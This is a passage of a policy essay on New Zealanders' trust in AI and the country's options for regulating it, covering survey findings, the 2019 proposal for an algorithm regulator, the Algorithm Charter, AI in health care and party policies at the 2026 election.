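Wrong information was also the problem least likely to put people off. Of those who had experienced it, 49% said they had stopped using that kind of service or were much less likely to use it again, compared with 66% of those who had struggled to reach a human. Companies that want to keep their customers may therefore have more reason to make humans easier to reach than to fix wrong answers, even though wrong answers may do more harm.

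One NZ argues that experience with AI is reducing trust in it, because trust fell most among regular users. This may be right, but the survey compares the regular users of 2026 with those of 2025, who are not necessarily the same people. Regular users grew from 26% to 29% of the population, so some of the fall could come from less enthusiastic people starting to use AI more often.

### Is distrust a problem?

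People can use AI a lot and still not trust it, because using it isn't the same as relying on it. Suppose an accountant has a chatbot draft her emails every day, but reads each one before sending it and never uses the chatbot for tax returns. She might well tell a pollster that she doesn't trust AI. Her colleague says he does trust it, and files tax returns it prepared without checking them. If the chatbot writes good emails but makes mistakes with tax, he relies on it too much and she doesn't, yet only his answer would raise the national trust figure.

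None of these surveys measures calibration, because none tested the tools people were using. The closest figures come from the Melbourne study's questions about work. In New Zealand, 51% had relied on AI output at work without checking its accuracy, compared with 66% across all the countries, and 46% had made mistakes because of AI, compared with 56%.

New Zealanders were less willing to trust AI, and fewer of them reported making mistakes with it or relying on it without checking its output. This would fit with distrust making people more careful. But the comparison is rough, because people in emerging economies report using AI more at work, which gives them more chances to make mistakes and to skip checking. A single unchecked email may also count the same as a habit of never checking.

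Andrew Lensen, who lectures on AI at Victoria University of Wellington, calls the distrust "a good thing, not a bad one" (Tribe, 2026, *Should we put the brakes on AI?*). He accepts that AI has many good uses, but fears that people who adopt it for its own sake will waste money and resources and cause unintended harm. New Zealand can't compete to build the largest models, so he would like it to become a critical and responsible adopter of them. Lensen and colleagues think local companies could use a reputation for responsible AI to stand out abroad.

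This is close to Maclaurin's advice about due diligence, and it is persuasive so long as the distrust responds to evidence, but some of it doesn't seem to. One NZ classes 24% of New Zealanders as "AI Avoiders", and 32% of those said nothing organisations could do would make them more comfortable with AI in customer service. People who reject every tool will avoid the bad ones but also lose the benefit of the good ones. On the podcast, Maclaurin gave the example of software that writes up a doctor's notes for the doctor to correct, which could free up time for patients who struggle to get an appointment.

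People who distrust AI can also ask for the wrong reassurance. In One NZ's survey, 59% said that evidence of human oversight would make them more comfortable with AI in customer service. But Maclaurin and his co-authors argued in 2019 that people who supervise a reliable machine tend to stop checking it. A company could reassure many of these customers by having an employee sign off on every decision, even if the employee never caught a mistake.

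## How can a country as small as New Zealand regulate AI?

In June 2018 Maclaurin told RNZ that Facebook and Google "really have to listen" when Europe passes a law, because Europe is a very big player. He said New Zealand is "a different environment". The European Union has about 450 million people and New Zealand just over five million. A company that dislikes a European rule will usually obey it to keep its customers there, but it could leave New Zealand with little loss.

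This is a good argument against trying to control how companies in California build their models, but not against having rules in New Zealand. A New Zealand law can still require a local bank, hospital or ministry to make specific checks before it uses a model. In the same interview, Maclaurin said the country needed to update its existing laws and pass new ones. He told the University of Otago that electoral law, for example, was starting to look old-fashioned. It deals with advertising and manifestos, while parties now use social media to show voters the one promise that their software predicts they will like.

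Waiting for judges to decide how old laws apply to AI is also riskier for a small country. *Government Use of Artificial Intelligence in New Zealand* (Gavaghan, Knott and colleagues, 2019), which Maclaurin co-wrote, cites earlier research that found a small country typically has few test cases.

A small country can still regulate its own departments, and the five authors started there for the practical reason that Knott gave. They thought regulating the technology giants was, if anything, more important, but would take slow international negotiations. Since governments and the technology giants use similar predictive models, lessons from regulating government would carry over. Liu (2025), in *Now’s our chance to lead on AI regulation*, gives what may be a better reason to start with the state, which is that AI adds to the power the state already has over people. For example, an immigrant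 can't choose a different immigration department the way a customer can change banks.

Maclaurin has remarked that simple rules rarely suit all the uses of AI, which suggests making rules for particular uses. His slides on the government's 2018 stocktake, *Government Use of Artificial Intelligence*, list both software that plans school bus routes and software that predicts whether an offender will return to prison. Requiring an official to approve every output might make sense for the prison software, but would waste time for the bus software.

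### The regulator that the 2019 report proposed

Gavaghan and colleagues wanted an independent regulator because the people whom an algorithm affects can seldom challenge it. They also doubted that the Privacy Commissioner, the Human Rights Commission and Statistics New Zealand could share the job. Agencies would have to deal with all three, and it wasn't clear that any of those bodies had the expertise to check an algorithm's accuracy.

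Under the proposal, an agency that wanted to use a new algorithm, or use an existing one in a new way, would first assess it internally. The agency would then send the regulator a report on privacy, human rights and transparency, with a rating of the algorithm's accuracy. The regulator could accept the plan, demand more information, impose conditions or, in rare cases, refuse permission. The agency would have to reassess the algorithm every year or every three years. The regulator would keep a register and publish an annual report listing each algorithm's inputs and outputs, except where people could use the information to game the system.

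New uses matter because a tool that is harmless in one role can be harmful in another. The authors mention a screening tool for young offenders, which would have raised quite different ethical questions if officials had used it to decide who went to boot camp.

They warned that human oversight could become a "regulatory placebo", but thought a person was useful when the software lacked a relevant fact. The Court of Appeal gave the example of an offender who becomes tetraplegic after his release, whose risk score would no longer mean much. They added that a right to human review does little for people unless agencies tell them that software was involved. They also suggested that officials form their own view before seeing the algorithm's answer, though they wanted more research on whether this works.

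David Parry, a computer scientist at Auckland University of Technology, thought this was too weak. He told the Science Media Centre that nobody can judge these systems just by inspecting them against a set of rules. He wanted a regulator like a medicines agency, which would demand independent studies showing that an algorithm works. This would address a gap in the proposal, since the accuracy rating would come from the agency that wanted the algorithm. But independent studies are slow and expensive, so it would make sense to reserve them for decisions such as parole or removing a child from a family.

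The proposal would also be harder to carry out now. Its authors thought reviewing existing algorithms wouldn't be especially onerous because there were so few. RNZ's *Govt algorithm use growing, regulation needed* (2019) reported 32 documented algorithms in 14 state agencies. In 2025, the Government Chief Digital Officer's *Cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)* counted 272 uses at 70 agencies, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because the later one covers more organisations and includes planned uses.

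A regulator would now have to separate risky uses of AI from the rest. The authors' model for this was the law on hazardous substances, which exempts anything below a minimum level of hazard. They also described a Canadian directive that imposes stricter requirements on federal agencies as the effects of a decision become harder to reverse.

### Why a list is not an audit

In Maclaurin's terms, the 2018 stocktake was a list, not an audit. The prison software, RoC\*RoI, illustrates the difference. It originally used ethnicity as an input. After a review in 2003, the Department of Corrections reduced the weight of ethnicity to zero. It found that adjusting the other inputs kept the predictions just as accurate, because those inputs were so closely correlated with ethnicity.

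Someone who read a list of inputs would therefore see no ethnicity and might conclude that the software treated Māori and other offenders alike. To check, an auditor would have to compare the predictions with what offenders went on to do. Among offenders rated as high risk, the auditor would compare the share of Māori who did not reoffend with the share of everyone else who did not. Maclaurin also asked when agencies should compare an algorithm's accuracy with that of other ways of deciding. If officials made more mistakes without the software, removing it could make things worse.

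An audit wouldn't settle every argument about fairness, because, as Gavaghan and colleagues note, fairness has several definitions and it may be impossible to satisfy them all at once. But an audit would at least let officials see what they were choosing between.

In July 2020 the government introduced the Algorithm Charter, which agencies can sign voluntarily. Those that do promise to explain how algorithms inform their decisions, manage bias, and give people a way to challenge the results. In a 2023 article on AI regulation, the Office of the Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor said that most government agencies had signed but that the Charter didn't address large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The government has since issued guidance for public servants on generative AI, according to *Government Releases New Zealand's First AI Strategy*, a summary by the law firm Buddle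 Findlay.

The Charter has similar aims to the 2019 proposal, but no outsider checks whether agencies keep their promises. It didn't create a regulator that could refuse permission, and it doesn't require agencies to publish their error rates.

A disclosure of AI use can reveal little. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), which has signed the Charter, disclosed in *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that it had used AI for some of the document's ideas, with human oversight. Readers can't tell which ideas came from AI or what the human reviewers changed.

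Knott, who co-wrote the 2019 report, has since put more weight on existing law. In *Re-Engineering NZ Govt Guidance for Trustworthy AI*, Bocacao, Knott and Lensen (2026) argue that the laws that promote good government already enforce best practice in government AI. They think the main opportunity is to combine the scattered guidance into a single manual. This would help officials who want to do the right thing, but the public couldn't tell from a manual whether officials had done it.

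### Health care as a test case

Another approach is to write separate rules for each sector. In 2023 Prime Minister Chris Hipkins requested a report on AI in health care. The Office of the Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor produced it, guided by a nine-member panel that included Maclaurin and Knott. *Capturing the benefits of AI in healthcare for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2023) went to the government just before that year's election and was published two months after it.

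The most useful of the 22 proposals in *Recommendations*, from the Office of the Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor, is that regulators should promote good methods of evaluating AI tools where they exist, and limit a tool's use where no such method exists yet. This would favour software that looks for tumours in scans over a chatbot that discusses symptoms, because doctors can compare the software's answers with later diagnoses. The panel also recommends assessing any AI tool for bias before the public health system launches it, and telling the public how error rates compare with those of care without AI.

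A less convincing recommendation is that automation should become the default once evaluations show clear gains in efficiency, because efficient software can still make serious mistakes. For example, a program might write a doctor's notes in half the time but sometimes leave out an allergy.

The recommendations call for a framework that would vary liability with the use, the risk and the level of supervision, but they don't say who should pay if an AI tool leaves something out of a patient's notes. In April 2024, participants at the Ministry of Health's *AI in Healthcare Workshop* (2024) observed that New Zealand regulates medical technology poorly and relies on the responsibility of individual practitioners, whereas its rules for medicines are much more formal. This puts the burden on a busy doctor who may have stopped checking the notes. The supplier is better placed to find an error that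 recurs in thousands of notes, so it should bear some of the responsibility.

The workshop reduced the recommendations to three immediate actions: a regulatory framework, a joint programme between the ministry and Health New Zealand, and talks with universities about a virtual centre of excellence. But several of the original recommendations relied on a new regulator under the Therapeutic Products Act 2023, which Parliament repealed in December 2024.

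At the time of the workshop, the public health system had not authorised large language models for consultations, but other parts of the health system were using AI note-taking software extensively. The state had much less control over private clinics than over its own hospitals, so rules that cover only government would leave out many patients.

### The options open now

Suppose a New Zealand employer buys an overseas recruitment tool that wrongly rejects qualified Māori applicants more often than other qualified applicants. The main proposals for regulating AI differ on who would have to discover the problem.

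Under the light-touch approach, it would probably be the applicants. The July 2025 strategy relies on existing law and voluntary guidance, and the best argument for it is that small firms can try new tools cheaply while New Zealand waits to see which foreign rules work. Penny Simmonds, the National Party's technology spokesperson, described this as being "fast followers of good practice", according to News Wire's *AI policy in New Zealand's 2026 election, party by party* (2026).

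The main drawback is that harm can go unnoticed. Discrimination is already illegal, but a rejected applicant sees only her own rejection and has little reason to suspect the software. Even people whose complaints are upheld may gain little. Gavaghan and colleagues describe a 2010 case in which the Privacy Commissioner found that an automated transfer of records to a credit reporter had broken the rules on accuracy, but the woman who complained couldn't show that it had harmed her.

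Regulators could make existing law more specific by writing codes under it. The Privacy Commissioner's code on biometric technology, such as facial recognition, took effect in November 2025. Codes are quicker to write than new laws, and they fit Maclaurin's point about simple rules because each can cover one kind of use. But a code is only as strong as the law behind it. In 2023, the Chief Science Advisor's office put the maximum fine under the Privacy Act at $10,000, compared with €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, under Europe's data protection law.

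Knott would add a national oversight body but not a New Zealand AI Act. In the Science Media Centre's *AI experts call for more regulation*, he argued that coalitions of countries should oversee the multinationals. New Zealand already contributes to some of this work, but misses other discussions because it has no AI safety institute. The national body would help Parliament notice when a bill on another subject affects AI. His example was a bill to make search engines negotiate payment for news, which matters more now that Google puts AI summaries above its links.

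This proposal fits the argument from size well because it doesn't require New Zealand to direct foreign companies by itself. But coordination alone wouldn't make the employer test its recruitment tool, and the body could only recommend a law requiring such tests.

In an open letter of 1 September 2025, Lensen, Chris McGavin and Cassandra Mudgway asked for both an oversight body and binding rules. McGavin is Lensen's co-director at a private AI firm, and Mudgway is a law lecturer. More than 20 experts, including Knott, signed the letter, as did the Green Party's co-leaders, according to The Spinoff's *Politicians are happy to use AI. Are they willing to regulate it?* The Science Media Centre published comments with the letter, but none from Maclaurin. In 2019 he supported regulating government algorithms, but that doesn't show whether he would back a law that also covers private employers.

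The letter proposes duties that increase with risk, so a spell checker would face few requirements and a facial recognition tool many more. At best, the employer would have to test the recruitment tool before using it, which would benefit applicants whether or not they suspected anything. But firms would have to pay for the tests, and a small country would have to find people who could check them. Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer who signed the letter, also warned that companies may leave restrictive countries for permissive ones. That risk is serious for rules about building AI but smaller for rules about using it, since a Dunedin employer is unlikely to move abroad to avoid testing its software.

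New Zealand could instead align itself with the EU's AI Act and gain some of the leverage that Maclaurin said it lacked. (He was talking about data protection, six years before the EU adopted the Act, so we can't infer his view of the Act from that remark.) Suppliers of recruitment tools will have to assess and document them for European customers, and New Zealand employers could ask for the same evidence. But the EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). New Zealand would be copying rules that have not yet taken effect and that the EU could change again without consulting it.

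Lensen called the Act a good starting point but said New Zealand didn't need anything so complex. For the recruitment tool, a short law would probably achieve most of the benefit by making the employer responsible for testing and letting it rely partly on the supplier's European documents. The employer would still need to test the tool on local applicants, because evidence from Europe is unlikely to show how it treats Māori.

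New Zealand may also have more influence abroad than one would expect from the size of its market. In *Could NZ’s next Christchurch Call be a push for fairer, safer AI?*, Lensen, Plaut and colleagues (2026) take as their model the Christchurch Call, the agreement on violent extremist content online that New Zealand and France launched after the 2019 mosque attacks. The Call shows that a small country can bring governments and technology companies together. But its commitments are voluntary, so it is weaker evidence that a small country can make those companies do something they don't want to do.

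### After the 2026 election

At the election on 7 November 2026, the parties offered voters different AI policies. National wanted to keep the 2025 strategy and opposed a separate AI office. ACT, one of its coalition partners, wanted someone in government to monitor developments overseas. The New Zealand Labour Party's *Making AI work for NZ* (2026) promised an Office of AI and standards to keep people accountable for decisions that affect others' lives.

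The Greens' policy came closest to the 2019 report. According to News Wire, they promised public registers of government AI, audits of high-risk algorithms and an office that would grow into an independent commission. But they also promised to end fully automated decisions in public services that could make a substantive difference to someone's life. If read strictly, that promise could stop the Accident Compensation Corporation's software from approving a simple claim without a human, even though the claimant gains nothing by waiting for human approval.

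No party's plan has yet become policy, because the election produced a hung parliament. Christopher Luxon, the caretaker prime minister, said talks with the small Opportunity Party would take "as long as it takes", according to Xinhua's *New Zealand PM says coalition negotiations could take time after election deadlock* (2026). On 6 December he was also preparing to serve as acting finance minister, one of several temporary arrangements reported in 1News' *Luxon steps in as acting finance minister as five ministers depart* (2026).

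The light-touch strategy therefore remains by default. An ACT member's bill against sexual deepfakes reached a select committee before the election, but it will go no further unless the new Parliament votes to revive it.
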